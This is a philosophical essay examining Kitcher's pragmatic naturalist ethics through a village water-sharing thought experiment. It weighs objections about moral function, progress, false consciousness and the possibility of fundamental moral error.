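In *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, Mantzavinos (2012) imagines a student questioning Kitcher. The student objects that the idea of a function is "crypto-normative", meaning that Kitcher presents it as purely factual although it contains a hidden judgment about how things ought to be. Someone might think so because, if the function of a canal is to carry water, a dry canal is a bad canal. Likewise, if the function of ethics is to remedy altruism failures, a code that leaves them in place is a bad code. Kitcher then seems to have drawn a conclusion about good and bad from history.

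Kitcher answers that the problems behind ethics would frustrate almost anyone, which he thinks observation can confirm. He compares this to the claim that human beings normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes, which biologists can support with evidence even though some people do not have 23. Someone who did not mind living in a tense and unreliable group would be unusual in much the way a colour-blind person is. Kitcher does not object if critics call such claims normative, as long as people can check them by ordinary observation and reasoning.

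This reply works well for thirst. Any household that needed 8 units of water and had only 5 would suffer, whatever its rank. The villagers could confirm this by putting a senior household on 5 units for a week, without first settling who was entitled to more.

But observation reveals more frustrations than the village can relieve. Almost anyone used to 15 units would resent having to manage on 10. If a condition is a problem whenever it would frustrate nearly everyone, then the seniors' loss under Revision A is a problem too. Kitcher allows for this, since he thinks groups sort people's desires through negotiation and endorse only some. The villagers would probably endorse the desire for enough to drink and reject the desire to keep a surplus. They would then be judging which frustrations matter, and they could not base that judgment on how common each one is.

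The word "normal" causes a similar difficulty, because it can mean "usual" or "healthy". Researchers can establish that something is usual, such as favouring relatives, but this by itself gives nobody a reason to keep or change a code. If "normal" means "healthy", it does suggest a reason to act, but it also contains an evaluation. Kitcher has shown that people can notice problems without a special ability to detect moral facts, which was one of his main aims, but he has not shown that noticing a problem settles what anyone ought to do about it.

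### Removing a cause or suppressing its symptoms

Villagers who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about whether the problem is the juniors' unmet need or the trouble the juniors make. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, accuses Kitcher of switching between these two problems by describing the purpose of ethics sometimes as remedying altruism failures and sometimes as avoiding the quarrels and other social costs they cause.

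The difference matters when there is a less demanding way to avoid the social costs. Suppose each senior household gave up 1 unit of water to hire guards who stopped the juniors from protesting. The seniors would keep 14 units each, whereas Revision B would leave them with 12. The quarrels would end, but the juniors would still be 3 units short. The guards are a good solution if ethics is for avoiding social costs, but no solution if it is for remedying altruism failures.

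In his book, Kitcher says that rule by a repressive elite treats only the symptoms of altruism failures and does not even belong to the ethical project. Buchanan points out that this follows only if the function of ethics is to remedy the failures themselves. Yet Kitcher also wants to explain how morality arose from something not yet moral, and for that he has to start with the symptoms, such as quarrels. Wanting fewer quarrels is not a moral commitment, but wanting to acknowledge everyone's wishes for its own sake "looks awfully like a moral commitment".

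Buchanan traces the slide to Kitcher's assumption that the members of early human groups were equally able to threaten one another. Each adult's help mattered so much that anyone could in effect veto a rule by refusing to cooperate. Keeping the peace therefore required responding to everyone, so it made no practical difference which function ethics had. The function began to matter once some people could coerce others. Buchanan observes that the world's best-off people are now good at protecting themselves from the harms of inequality without reducing it.

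Kitcher replies that Buchanan reads too much into the term "altruism failure". He says the term leaves open how much weight other people's wishes deserve, so he denies that he assumed a moral ideal at the start.

This is a good defence of his account of how ethics began, but it does not explain why people should go on treating the cause once they no longer depend on one another. Kitcher's comparison of limited altruism to a disease makes the choice look easier than it is. A patient who treats the pain but ignores the infection harms himself, because he has both. In the village, the juniors are thirsty, but the seniors would bear the burden of the cure. The seniors might find that hiring guards isn't worth it, because thirsty households stop helping with the harvest. But if guards turned out to be cheap and effective, the seniors would need some other reason not to hire them.

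Buchanan suggests that people could have found such a reason by reflecting on their rules until they came to value responding to others even when they could safely ignore them. Kitcher accepts that he says too little about moral reasoning in his book and proposes adding standards of reasoning to his ideal conversation. This would improve the conversation, but the case against the guards would then depend on the reasons people give one another, not only on the function of ethics.

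### Equal shares or more water

Suppose the villagers agree that the problem is thirst and have narrowed the choice to Revisions A and B. They then learn that the seniors would maintain the canals in return for their larger share under B. This would reduce leakage and raise the supply from 120 units to 132. If every household's share under B grew in proportion, each senior household would get 13.2 units instead of 12, and each junior household 8.8 instead of 8. The supply would stay at 120 under A.

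| | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|
| Total water | 120 | 132 |
| Each senior household | 10 | 13.2 |
| Each junior household | 10 | 8.8 |
| Gap between senior and junior | 0 | 4.4 |
| Households with at least 8 units | 12 | 12 |

A distributes water more equally and gives the worst-off households 1.2 units more than B does, but B provides 12 more units in total. Both revisions leave every household with enough, so the villagers cannot choose between them by asking which one solves the problem. To judge which solves it better, they have to decide whether "better" means more equal, better for the worst off, or more water in total.

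New facts could still make the choice easier. If a household turned out to need 9 units, only B would leave the juniors short. The villagers could also find out how large a share the seniors require. If the seniors would maintain the canals for 12 units each, 60 units would remain for the juniors, or 10 each, so the juniors would do as well as under A and the seniors would do better. If the seniors would do the work for an equal share, everyone could have 11 units. But the seniors could decide to accept less, so their terms are not fixed like the rainfall, and whether they ought to accept less is itself a moral question.

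If the seniors hold out for 13.2 units, the village faces what Kitcher calls a functional conflict. In his history, the earliest rules required people to share scarce resources so that everyone in a small band would have enough. This encouraged people to produce more, which led to specialised work and wider ambitions, and eventually to inequality. Revision A serves the older function of ethics, and B serves a later one. O'Connor and colleagues consider this conflict between equal distribution and a larger total to be Kitcher's clearest example, but still not a very clear one.

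Even if the villagers considered only the original function, they might be unable to rank the two revisions. Buchanan notes that a rule can acknowledge everyone's wishes and still give them very unequal weight, so indefinitely many rules, from strictly equal to extremely unequal, would count as remedies for altruism failure. A senior household could say B is one of them, since it gives every junior household more than it needs.

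Kitcher considers two simple definitions of progress for cases of functional conflict and rejects both. One counts a change as progress only if no function suffers. A village could then make no progress by moving from A to B or from B to A, so whichever revision it adopted first would stay. The other counts a change as progress if it serves any function better, even if others suffer. The village could then switch between A and B every year and make progress each time.

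Kitcher thinks people should instead weigh each package of gains and losses in light of the problems that gave rise to the different functions. He accepts that this requires what he calls a normative stance, a set of proposals about what is good, how people should discuss ethics, and which present conflicts need attention. In *Genealogies of Ethics*, Adams (2012) says Kitcher's most useful contribution is the idea that ethics is a social technology, but he finds an oversight in Kitcher's account of its function. Kitcher agrees with Adams that the history is incomplete, because people still have to decide how to proceed when functions conflict.

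### Coherence and continuity

Kitcher recommends a stance that gives priority to the original function of ethics. In Mantzavinos's dialogue, Kitcher explains that the goal of equally satisfying basic needs has since broadened into giving everyone an equal opportunity for a worthwhile life. He supports the stance by arguing that its parts fit together and that it continues what people have long been doing. O'Connor and colleagues argue that coherence and continuity may distinguish this stance from the alternatives but do not justify it.

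Coherence is too easy to achieve. According to O'Connor and colleagues, many simplistic codes are coherent, but few of us would want to live under them. The village could rank people by age in everything, from access to water to who speaks first at meetings, and its code would be very coherent.

Continuity excludes many more codes, but O'Connor and colleagues ask why it should count in a code's favour. Kitcher may be right that people cannot rebuild their values from nothing, but this limit on what they can do does not make keeping old values a virtue. The village's history would not help much anyway, because it includes both respect for seniority and help for neighbours in need, and A and B each continue part of it.

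Kitcher's own examples of progress support this criticism. O'Connor and colleagues point out that abolition and the expansion of women's rights broke with existing practice in important ways. We would still call them progress if we learned that they had made our ethics less coherent overall, because we judge them by the values we care about most. The critics suspect that Kitcher has found some of his own values in parts of the history of ethics and has claimed special authority for them because they appear there. They share many of those values, but think people can defend them only with ordinary moral reasons, such as how a policy affects those who deserve concern.

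### Starting from existing commitments

O'Connor and colleagues present their criticism as a version of David Hume's challenge to explain how anyone could reason from what is to what ought to be. Kitcher replies that the challenge wrongly assumes that people first collect facts and then have to extract values from them. He says that people actually grow up with a mixture of factual beliefs and ethical commitments, which they revise throughout their lives. He refers to Otto Neurath's comparison of inquirers to sailors who must rebuild their ship while sailing in it. For Kitcher, the proper question is how a group should revise its existing beliefs and commitments when it learns something new.

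The villagers, for example, might already believe that no household should go thirsty while another has water to spare. When they discover that the juniors need 8 units, they conclude that the code should change. One of their premises was already an "ought", so they have not derived an "ought" from an "is".

On this view, coherence has a more limited role than O'Connor and colleagues suppose. Kitcher uses it to compare ways of developing commitments that people already have, rather than to justify a code from scratch. He argues that giving priority to the original function of ethics is more coherent than setting it aside. He compares this reasoning to how chemists, over two decades, gave up the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and adopted Lavoisier's account. Nobody can state a formal rule that the chemists followed, but their arguments made the change reasonable.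 Kitcher thinks people could similarly come to see today's worldwide tensions as resembling those within early human groups, and could reasonably extend their concern for others.

This is a good answer to Hume's challenge. No inquiry, including chemistry, starts from nothing, and it would be unfair to demand that ethics should. But the villagers' existing commitments support both revisions. If they value equality and also want as much water as possible, they cannot choose between A and B on the basis of those values alone. More evidence may not help them in the way chemists could expect further experiments to help, because the villagers may already know exactly how much water each revision would provide.

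Another version of Kitcher's answer, in Mantzavinos's dialogue, is to consider whether people changed their codes by processes that were likely to lead to progress. Braddock and Rosenberg doubt that the kind of long-term progress Kitcher needs is likely. Functional conflict is another difficulty, because people must decide how to weigh the functions a process serves before they can tell whether it leads to progress.

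### A dissenter with different commitments

Otto, the senior householder who cares more about rank than about his relatives' thirst, also starts from his existing commitments, which favour the present code. If he has to compromise, he will prefer B.

Kitcher would invite Otto to join the conversation, but he acknowledges that people with different priorities seem free to reject both his conception of the good and his rules for discussion. He replies that anyone who proposes an alternative must make sure its parts fit together. Otto can meet this requirement. He thinks that rank makes village life worthwhile, that the elders should therefore decide how to share the water, and that the drought has made the juniors forget their place.

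Kitcher tells people who reject ethics altogether that it rescued our ancestors from an uneasy and limited life, and asks them what they would put in its place. This is a reasonable question for someone who wants no rules, but Otto wants rules that favour seniors. O'Connor and colleagues add that showing nobody could live by a sceptic's doubts does not answer those doubts. For example, nobody can live without expecting the future to resemble the past, but this does not show that the expectation is justified.

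Kitcher also thinks that history can reveal distortions in ethics. Like Cofnas, he thinks that early human groups were largely egalitarian and that hierarchies came later. Buchanan questions whether early societies were so equal, since many small-scale societies studied in modern times have treated women as inferior. Kitcher finds that evidence controversial and relies on other studies, including research on how the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people, maintain equality. Even if Kitcher is right about the history, Otto can say that ethics improved when hierarchy replaced equality. To call the change a distortion, we need a view of what ethics should be like, and we can't get that view from the order of events.

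Kitcher's reply therefore helps people who share enough of his commitments and want to know how to develop them, but it does not show that Otto has made a mistake. O'Connor and colleagues think we should accept this, much as Street does in the case of the coherent Caligula. They would call such opponents cruel or unfair and defend their own values against them, without claiming that they misunderstand what ethics is.

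### Which procedure should the village use?

Kitcher would have the whole community weigh the functions against one another. But its members would first have to agree on a procedure for deciding, and different procedures lead to different results even when everyone accepts the same facts.

Suppose each villager chooses between A and B without knowing whether she will belong to a senior or a junior household, and thinks each equally likely. Under A, her household is certain to get 10 units. Under B, it will get either 13.2 or 8.8, an average of 11. She should choose B if she wants the highest average, but A if she wants the best worst-case result, because 10 is more than 8.8.

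The villagers could instead compare what each household stands to lose. Each senior household would get 3.2 units less under A than under B, while each junior household would get only 1.2 units less under B than under A. If the village wants to minimize the largest loss to any household, it will choose B. If it gives priority to the households with the least water, it will choose A. If every household has to consent to a change, the village might keep whichever revision it already has, since the juniors could block a move from A to B and the seniors could block a move from B to A.

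All these procedures apply the same rule to every household, so requiring impartiality does not decide between them. To choose between the highest average and the best worst case, the villagers have to decide how much a larger total matters compared with the position of the worst off, which is largely what they disagreed about. They could use another procedure to choose the procedure, but they would have to choose that one too. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that data about human behaviour cannot determine which constructivist procedure is correct, which is a related difficulty for people who want to give AI systems a procedure for working out values.

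Kitcher makes a similar point against constructivists. If a reformer such as Woolman had used some procedure to conclude that slavery was wrong, knowing that his society disagreed would have given him good grounds to wonder whether the procedure was suitable. But people who reach an unpopular conclusion by imagining Kitcher's ideal conversation have the same grounds for doubt.

The student in Mantzavinos's dialogue accuses Kitcher of inconsistency, because Kitcher says that norms should come out of an ideal discussion but also recommends some himself. He suggests, for example, that medical researchers should work less on diet pills and more on infectious diseases in poor countries. But Kitcher can consistently do both, just as a villager can argue for A at a meeting and still accept the meeting's decision to adopt B.

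The student's better objection is that if Kitcher's recommendations and method are both only proposals, it is unclear what authority either has, or why anyone should call the outcome progress. Kitcher accepts that his proposals cannot be fully justified until others have considered and endorsed them. This position is modest and consistent, but people can endorse a procedure only by relying on values they already have. If the villagers all accept equal participation, they can reasonably use it to choose between A and B, but the result will still depend on moral assumptions.

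### Do realists rank solutions any better?

Moral realists can say that either A or B is better, or that they are equally good, regardless of how anyone weighs the functions of ethics or which procedure the village uses. But the villagers still need a way to find out which of these is true. A realist who uses reflective equilibrium would consult her considered judgments about equality, need and the value of having more water. Since some of these favour A and others B, she has to decide which to trust, just as the pragmatist has to decide which function matters more. Another realist might trust different ones. Spizzirri notes that competing realist theories differ radically on which moral facts there are.

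Naturalists such as Boyd expect the things that meet human needs to support one another, so they may hope to do better by studying those needs. But in the village, equality and a plentiful supply do not support each other, at least while the seniors insist on their larger share. Boyd could measure how each revision affected people's health and friendships, which might reveal an advantage nobody had noticed. If A did better in some respects and B in others, he would have the same difficulty as Kitcher.

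Kitcher says he cannot see how moral realism could supply more justification than people get from discussing their problems together. He seems to be right about the choice between A and B. Realists do have a simple explanation of why villagers might keep arguing after agreeing on all the facts and holding a fair vote. The villagers think there is a right answer and the vote may have missed it. Kitcher has to allow that there may be no right answer, since he accepts that two villages could keep different codes and both go on making progress. A realist who thinks that at least one of these villages must be mistaken still has to explain how the villages could find out which.

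## Can everyone be satisfied and still be wrong?

Otto's neighbours at least know that they disagree with him. There might be no disagreement in the village under Revision C, which teaches the juniors that they are due 5 units, or Revision D, which takes water from the hamlet downstream.

Most people would still call both revisions wrong, and realists can agree if the moral facts make them wrong. Without appealing to such facts, pragmatists and constructivists have to show that the villagers have left a problem unsolved, followed a bad procedure or misjudged what their own values require, which is difficult when no villager complains.

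### Equality as far as cooperation requires

In *Function and Truth in Ethics*, Michael Smith argues that Kitcher's account of ethical truth would make many of Kitcher's own moral beliefs false. Kitcher says the function of ethics is to remedy altruism failures. But he defines truth in terms of progress, so he cannot measure progress by what is right. Smith thinks Kitcher has to measure it by whether people go on cooperating, in which case ethics only needs to remedy the failures that would disrupt cooperation. It would then be false that women are men's equals, and true only that they are equals as far as men's failure to treat them equally would interfere with cooperation.

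Suppose the junior households would stop helping with the harvest if they got fewer than 7 units each. The seniors need their help, so each senior household reduces its share from 15 units to 13, and each junior household gets 7. The juniors are still 1 unit short of what they need, but everyone cooperates. On Smith's reading of Kitcher, the juniors are owed 7 units and it is false that they are owed 8.

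Smith adds that a belief in full equality could help the powerful concede less. Suppose everyone in the village comes to believe that juniors and seniors are equals. The juniors trust the seniors to act on this belief eventually, so they agree to keep working for 6 units. Each senior household now keeps 14. The belief makes cooperation easier, but on this account it is false, because the rule that keeps the village cooperating gives a junior household less than half of a senior household's share. Smith thinks something like this has happened between men and women. Women may press for fewer changes if they believe men already accept their equality and will make the changes willingly.

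Smith makes the same argument about animals. Kitcher suggests that when people domesticated animals, they formed something like a society with them, and that the idea that it is good to relieve pain wherever it occurs grew naturally out of earlier moral ideas. He also thinks that people who inflict pain become worse people. Smith finds this plausible as moral reasoning, but says Kitcher's theory does not justify it. People ignore vast amounts of human and animal pain and cooperate as well as ever, so the theory implies only that they should relieve pain when ignoring it would disrupt their cooperation. By the same reasoning, if the village needs nothing from the hamlet, it owes the hamlet no water.

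Kitcher can deny that cooperation is the measure. He told Buchanan that people have to remedy limited altruism itself, as well as the quarrels it causes, and a share of 7 units leaves the juniors' need unmet. But his reason was that limited altruism causes too much trouble to leave alone, and in Smith's examples people leave much of it alone without much trouble. Smith's objection therefore succeeds against *The Ethical Project*, unless Kitcher adds that responding to others matters for its own sake.

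### Explaining a reform and justifying it

Smith borrows a distinction from Amia Srinivasan, who reviewed *The Ethical Project* for the London Review of Books in 2012. She asks why Sarah believes it is good to keep promises. We could answer by describing how promising evolved, or by giving the reasons Sarah might offer, such as the special duty people take on when they make a promise. A complete account of how promising evolved could still leave open whether Sarah is right.

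Srinivasan thinks Kitcher explains the women's movement when he should be justifying it. According to Kitcher, people learned that women raised in different conditions wanted things that custom had denied them, that women found them satisfying, and that public life did not ruin family life. He adds that traditionalists gave in partly because they wanted a quieter life. Srinivasan replies that the equality of men and women is what justifies feminism, whether or not equality caused much trouble at home.

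Some of the facts in Kitcher's explanation can also serve as reasons. If women want to vote and benefit from voting, a campaigner can cite this as a reason to let them vote. The traditionalists' wish for quiet is different, since it would have been satisfied just as well if women had never complained. And if the case for reform depends on what women want, it is unclear what Kitcher could say about a society in which women had learned not to want the vote.

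### When the oppressed do not complain

Kitcher (2022) later distinguished problems of exclusion, in which oppressed people complain and others ignore them, from problems of false consciousness, in which oppressed people adopt their society's judgments and do not protest.

Kitcher (2021), in *Problems of False Consciousness*, explains this second kind of problem in terms of ideals of the self, which are answers to the question of how to live. A community's moral practice may reserve some of these ideals for one group, although members of another group could benefit from pursuing them. False consciousness arises when at least some of those excluded agree that the ideals are not for them. In the extreme case everyone agrees, so nobody complains. Kitcher's main example is the traditional view of women's proper role. If women do not protest, even sympathetic men may reasonably conclude that nothing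 is wrong.

Real cases are usually less extreme. Some women campaigned against votes for women, and Wilson uses them as an example of false consciousness in *Does False Consciousness Necessarily Preclude Moral Blameworthiness?* Wilson describes false consciousness as a set of ignorant attitudes that resist evidence, in people who otherwise reason soundly. Oppression produces these attitudes, and they motivate people to sustain the oppression. If the attitudes resist evidence, better information may not be enough to change them.

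Revision C is easier to criticise than the traditional view of women, because a junior household with 5 units stays thirsty whatever it believes. A closer comparison would be a custom that only seniors can serve as canal wardens. Suppose the village adopts Revision B, which gives every household at least 8 units, but the juniors grow up believing that the wardens' work does not suit people like them. Nobody goes thirsty or complains, but a junior who would have loved the work never considers it.

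Kitcher's remedy is for societies to review such restrictions periodically, even if nobody has challenged them, and he gives philosophers a role in making sure this happens. As Kellogg explains the principle, people should judge how urgent a review is by estimating how much suffering and confinement a restriction would be causing if the beliefs behind it were unwarranted. Kitcher also adds a safeguard for when somebody does complain. If the seniors said that a junior's complaint about the canals deserved no sympathy because juniors were unfit for such work, the village would have to inquire further into whether they were unfit.

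### Does periodic review follow from the procedure?

If Kitcher's procedure is what makes revisions correct, it should also provide his reason for periodic reviews. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that it does not.

The paper begins by listing mistakes that could keep people from complaining. They might think that a custom is natural or inevitable, or that whatever benefits the seniors benefits everyone. They might also hold a self-fulfilling belief. For example, if people refuse to educate women because they think women cannot learn, the women's ignorance will seem to prove them right. Kitcher's requirement that participants have the best available information can correct all of these mistakes. The villagers could find out that juniors know little about canals because nobody teaches them.

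A belief may also seem obvious only because the seniors have always decided whose opinions count. Kitcher appears to expect people to abandon such a belief once they learn where it came from. But a belief with a bad origin can still be correct, and a junior might say she would have reached the same view in complete freedom. A realist could answer that beliefs formed in this way are unlikely to match the moral facts. A pure proceduralist cannot say this, because he recognises no such facts. Condemning the way the seniors shaped the belief does not help either, since the belief itself might survive a fair discussion.

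The paper considers one more defence, based on Buchanan's argument that people take moral and practical risks when they defer too much to supposed authorities. A proceduralist might say that juniors who defer to seniors will deliberate badly in future. But if a correct result is simply whatever the procedure produces, it is hard to say what they risk getting wrong as long as the village follows it. The paper concludes that unless Kitcher appeals to a standard outside the procedure, he has to give up the claim that there is an obligation to act even when nobody complains, and it leans towards giving up that claim. On that view, the women who did object to their position were victims of exclusion, which Kitcher can recognise within his procedure.

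Kitcher has a partial defence that the paper does not discuss. The organisers of a lottery have reason to inspect the machine even if no player has complained, because a faulty machine would make the draw unfair. Likewise, villagers who are committed to an informed conversation among equals have reason to check from time to time that the juniors are informed and that others treat them as equals. They can do this without first knowing what the juniors are due.

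This justifies only some of the reviews Kitcher wants. A village has many customs that nobody complains about, such as who leads the singing at festivals, and it can't review them all. Kitcher would start with those most likely to cause suffering and confinement. To follow his advice, the villagers have to believe that confinement matters even when nobody resents it. Most people would accept that, but it is a moral belief that the procedure did not produce.

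### Including everyone affected

Kitcher's requirement to include everyone with a stake in a proposal is his best answer to Revision D, because it lets the hamlet refuse. It helps less with those who cannot take part. If the village drained a spring that took a century to refill, most of the people harmed would not yet have been born. Kitcher told Justice Everywhere that sympathising with future generations takes moral imagination, which he thinks moral education should develop. But a villager may imagine others' needs wrongly, and future people and animals, unlike the hamlet's people, cannot correct the mistake.

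Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, identifies a further difficulty, which is that including everyone can conflict with requiring participants to be virtuous. Suppose the people of the hamlet are so angry about Revision D that they refuse to sympathise with anyone in the village. The villagers could exclude them for lacking sympathy, but then nobody would be left to object to D. If the villagers include them, the conversation no longer meets Kitcher's conditions.

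Inclusion also does little about Revision C, because the juniors are already at the meeting and speak in favour of their own 5 units. Srinivasan makes the general point in the London Review of Books that fear and false consciousness are effective ways to get people to agree on bad ideas.

*Political Epistemology and Social Critique* (Haslanger 2020) proposes consciousness raising as a way to expose such ideas. People compare their experiences and may discover that what each took for a private failing is part of a common pattern. The juniors might find that each household had blamed itself for a poor garden when all of them had too little water. In related work, Haslanger argues that reflective equilibrium is not enough under ideology, which is roughly a set of shared ideas and practices that sustains injustice. Including people with different experiences is not enough either if everyone takes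 those people's accounts at face value.

The seniors could hold meetings too, and persuade each other that Revision B was an act of persecution. Haslanger accepts that people can seem to raise their consciousness without gaining any justified insight, and she sets out conditions for telling the difference. When those conditions hold, a group has a real claim on others, though a fair democratic process may still decide against it. Both groups in the village might feel equally sure that they had seen through an illusion, so the village would need a way to assess what each had concluded.

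### What people would want if informed and free

We could also ask what the juniors would want if they were informed and free, rather than what they want now. This is fairly easy to answer for water, since people who knew they needed 8 units would be unlikely to choose 5. It is much harder for the wardens' post. A junior might know exactly what wardens do and how the custom began, be under no threat, and still not want the job. Her upbringing shaped her preference, but the seniors' preferences were shaped by their upbringing too.

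*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* points out that every society limits what its members come to want, and that some of these limits are legitimate. People therefore suffer from false consciousness only if the limits they accept are in some sense illegitimate. If freedom means freedom from illegitimate limits, the villagers need a moral standard before they can work out what a free junior would want. Srinivasan similarly thinks Kitcher's appeal to ideal conditions moves him closer to realism, because people who try to meet those conditions seem to be pursuing an objective ideal.

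The village could learn something from an experiment without settling what freedom is. It could appoint several juniors as wardens for a season, then ask them whether they wanted to continue. Kitcher favours tolerant communities partly because they let people try different ways of living and compare the results. If most of the new wardens wanted to stay, the custom had probably been depriving juniors of something they would value. The evidence would not be conclusive, since doing the work might have changed what they wanted rather than revealed what they already wanted.

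Constructivists can test the juniors' beliefs against their other values. On Street's view, a junior who thinks the post is not for her is mistaken if she holds a deeper conviction that people should do whatever work they are best at. If her upbringing has shaped all her values to fit her rank, she may not be mistaken. Korsgaard's argument, if it worked, would apply even in that case. A junior who thought her needs counted for less because of her rank would be failing to value her own humanity, so she would be wrong about herself, as the seniors are.

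Smith defends another argument in the Kantian tradition, which would count against both C and D even if nobody complained. He starts from the idea that agents are things that realise their desires, so an ideal agent could realise any desire she had and would know whatever she needed to know about the world. These abilities can conflict, as when a farmer wants to believe that his crop is healthy whether or not it is. Smith argues that an ideal agent avoids such conflicts by having two dominant desires: not to interfere with her use of these abilities, and to do what she can to ensure she has them, now and in the future. He then argues that she cannot consistently limit these desires to herself, so she must want to help everyone and interfere with no one. On his view, what a person has reason to do depends on what her ideal counterpart would want her to do.

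If all this is right, the seniors have strong reasons against both revisions. Teaching the juniors that 5 units is their due interferes with their knowledge of their own situation, and taking the hamlet's water interferes with almost everything its people want to do. Smith accepts that some of his premises may be false. A senior would probably dispute the step from himself to others, since he can say he protects his future abilities only because they will be his. Smith replies that each agent is just one among many, but the senior may not see why this should change what he wants.

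### Moral judgments as endorsements of norms

Smith also suggests a simpler solution, in which Kitcher keeps his account of the function of ethics but replaces his account of truth with expressivism. On this view, someone who says that women are men's equals endorses a norm that requires people to treat them as equals. Smith imagines noticing that everyone, including himself, lives by rules that treat women as equals only as far as cooperation requires. He could expect this never to change and still condemn those rules and recommend better ones, even if cooperation between men and women became more difficult as a result.

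An expressivist can therefore condemn Revision C even though every villager accepts it, and Revision D even though the hamlet can do nothing about it. She can also condemn a future in which she has come to approve of C, because she judges that future by the norms she accepts now.

Kitcher objects that expressivists cannot explain moral progress unless they say what makes later emotions more "apt" than earlier ones. Smith replies that "apt" is ambiguous. If an apt emotion is one that supports rules that keep people cooperating, expressivists can use Kitcher's own explanation without approving of the cooperation. If it is an emotion that leads people to make true moral claims, expressivists answer by endorsing some emotions over others. This answer is consistent, but it does not give anyone a way to check their emotions, and Otto would endorse the ones that favour rank.

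Minimal truth does not provide a check either. Gamester (2021) explains in *Fallibility without Facts* that minimal truth helps a speaker restate her opinion but not understand how it could be mistaken. Expressivists need another account of what she is worried about when she thinks she might be wrong.

### Egan's objection to Blackburn

The expressivist Simon Blackburn offered such an account in 1998. As a quasi-realist, he tries to show that expressivists can say most of what realists say about moral truth and error. Blackburn admires people who are informed, sensitive, mature, imaginative and coherent, and he knows that people who lack these qualities form bad opinions. He thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he is an exception. So when he worries that one of his moral opinions is mistaken, he is worrying that he would give it up if he improved in these ways. A villager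 who accepts Revision C can likewise worry that the whole village would reject it if they knew more or had more imagination.

Andy Egan replied in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that this account fails for fundamental errors, which no improvement in a person's outlook would remove. Suppose Ines's judgment that need matters more than rank would survive every improvement in her outlook. On Blackburn's account, she cannot make sense of the idea that it is mistaken. Now suppose Otto's opposite judgment is just as stable. Ines disagrees with him, so she has to say that he is mistaken. She therefore thinks that Otto could be wrong in a way that she could not, and Otto can say the same about her. If the whole village shared Ines's fundamental judgment, each villager could rule out that they were all fundamentally wrong.

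In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, Ridge says Egan suggests that quasi-realists have no alternative to Blackburn's account, and that its failure would therefore refute quasi-realism.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that he had described what it is to worry about being in error, not what error is. On this account, Ines can't infer "I am right" from "no improvement would change my mind". To find out whether she is right, she has to think about need and rank. This removes the guarantee that Egan objected to, but it doesn't explain what Ines is wondering if she supposes that no improvement would change her mind and still wonders whether she is wrong.

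Lenman suggests in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) that we can weaken Egan's objection by treating smugness as a vice. A smug person refuses to listen or reconsider, and Ines can avoid this by taking Otto's arguments seriously. This shows that an expressivist can be humble, which is probably what matters most in a village meeting. But Egan's objection was also about what Ines can coherently think, and taking Otto seriously does not change that.

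Gamester thinks the earlier replies, including Blackburn's and Lenman's, are inadequate. He proposes that when two reasonable outlooks conflict fundamentally, it can be indeterminate which is correct. Ines then no longer has an advantage over Otto. But if Otto's outlook counts as reasonable, she also has to give up her claim that he is definitely wrong, and she may find that harder to accept than being a little smug.

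### Possible errors and detectable errors

Whether everyone could be wrong is a separate question from whether anyone could find out. On all the main positions, a whole community can be wrong in a way that later conversation, argument or reflection might correct. Realists also say that everyone could be wrong even after considering all the evidence and arguments and making every improvement they could.

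In *Feminism and Pragmatism*, Lovibond quotes the pragmatist Richard Rorty's description of the realist view that people make moral progress by getting better at seeing the reality behind illusions. Rorty thought that feminists were helping to create women rather than describing them more accurately. A realist can say that a woman who accepted her place in 1700 was wrong about what she was owed, even if no one had thought of an alternative, but it is harder for Rorty to say what she was wrong about.

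People horrified by Revision C may want to say that it would be wrong even if no amount of reflection led anyone to object. Realists can say this, and so can expressivists, who would be condemning C by the norms they accept now. Kitcher can say it only if people in an ideal conversation would reject C, and Street only if somebody's values count against C. Srinivasan observes that no theory of ethics, including realism, will stop people determined to do evil, but she worries that under Kitcher's theory evil might turn out to be good.

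Realists have no such advantage in detecting errors. If a doctor visited the village a generation after it adopted Revision C and found that junior children were ill more often than senior children, a realist would use this evidence much as Kitcher or Dewey would. To learn whether the wardens' custom was a mistake, a realist would also want to see how juniors did in the post. If juniors who had tried the post returned to their old work and said they preferred it, the realist could still say that the custom wronged them, but would have to rely on the same kind of moral judgment that had led the village to accept the custom.
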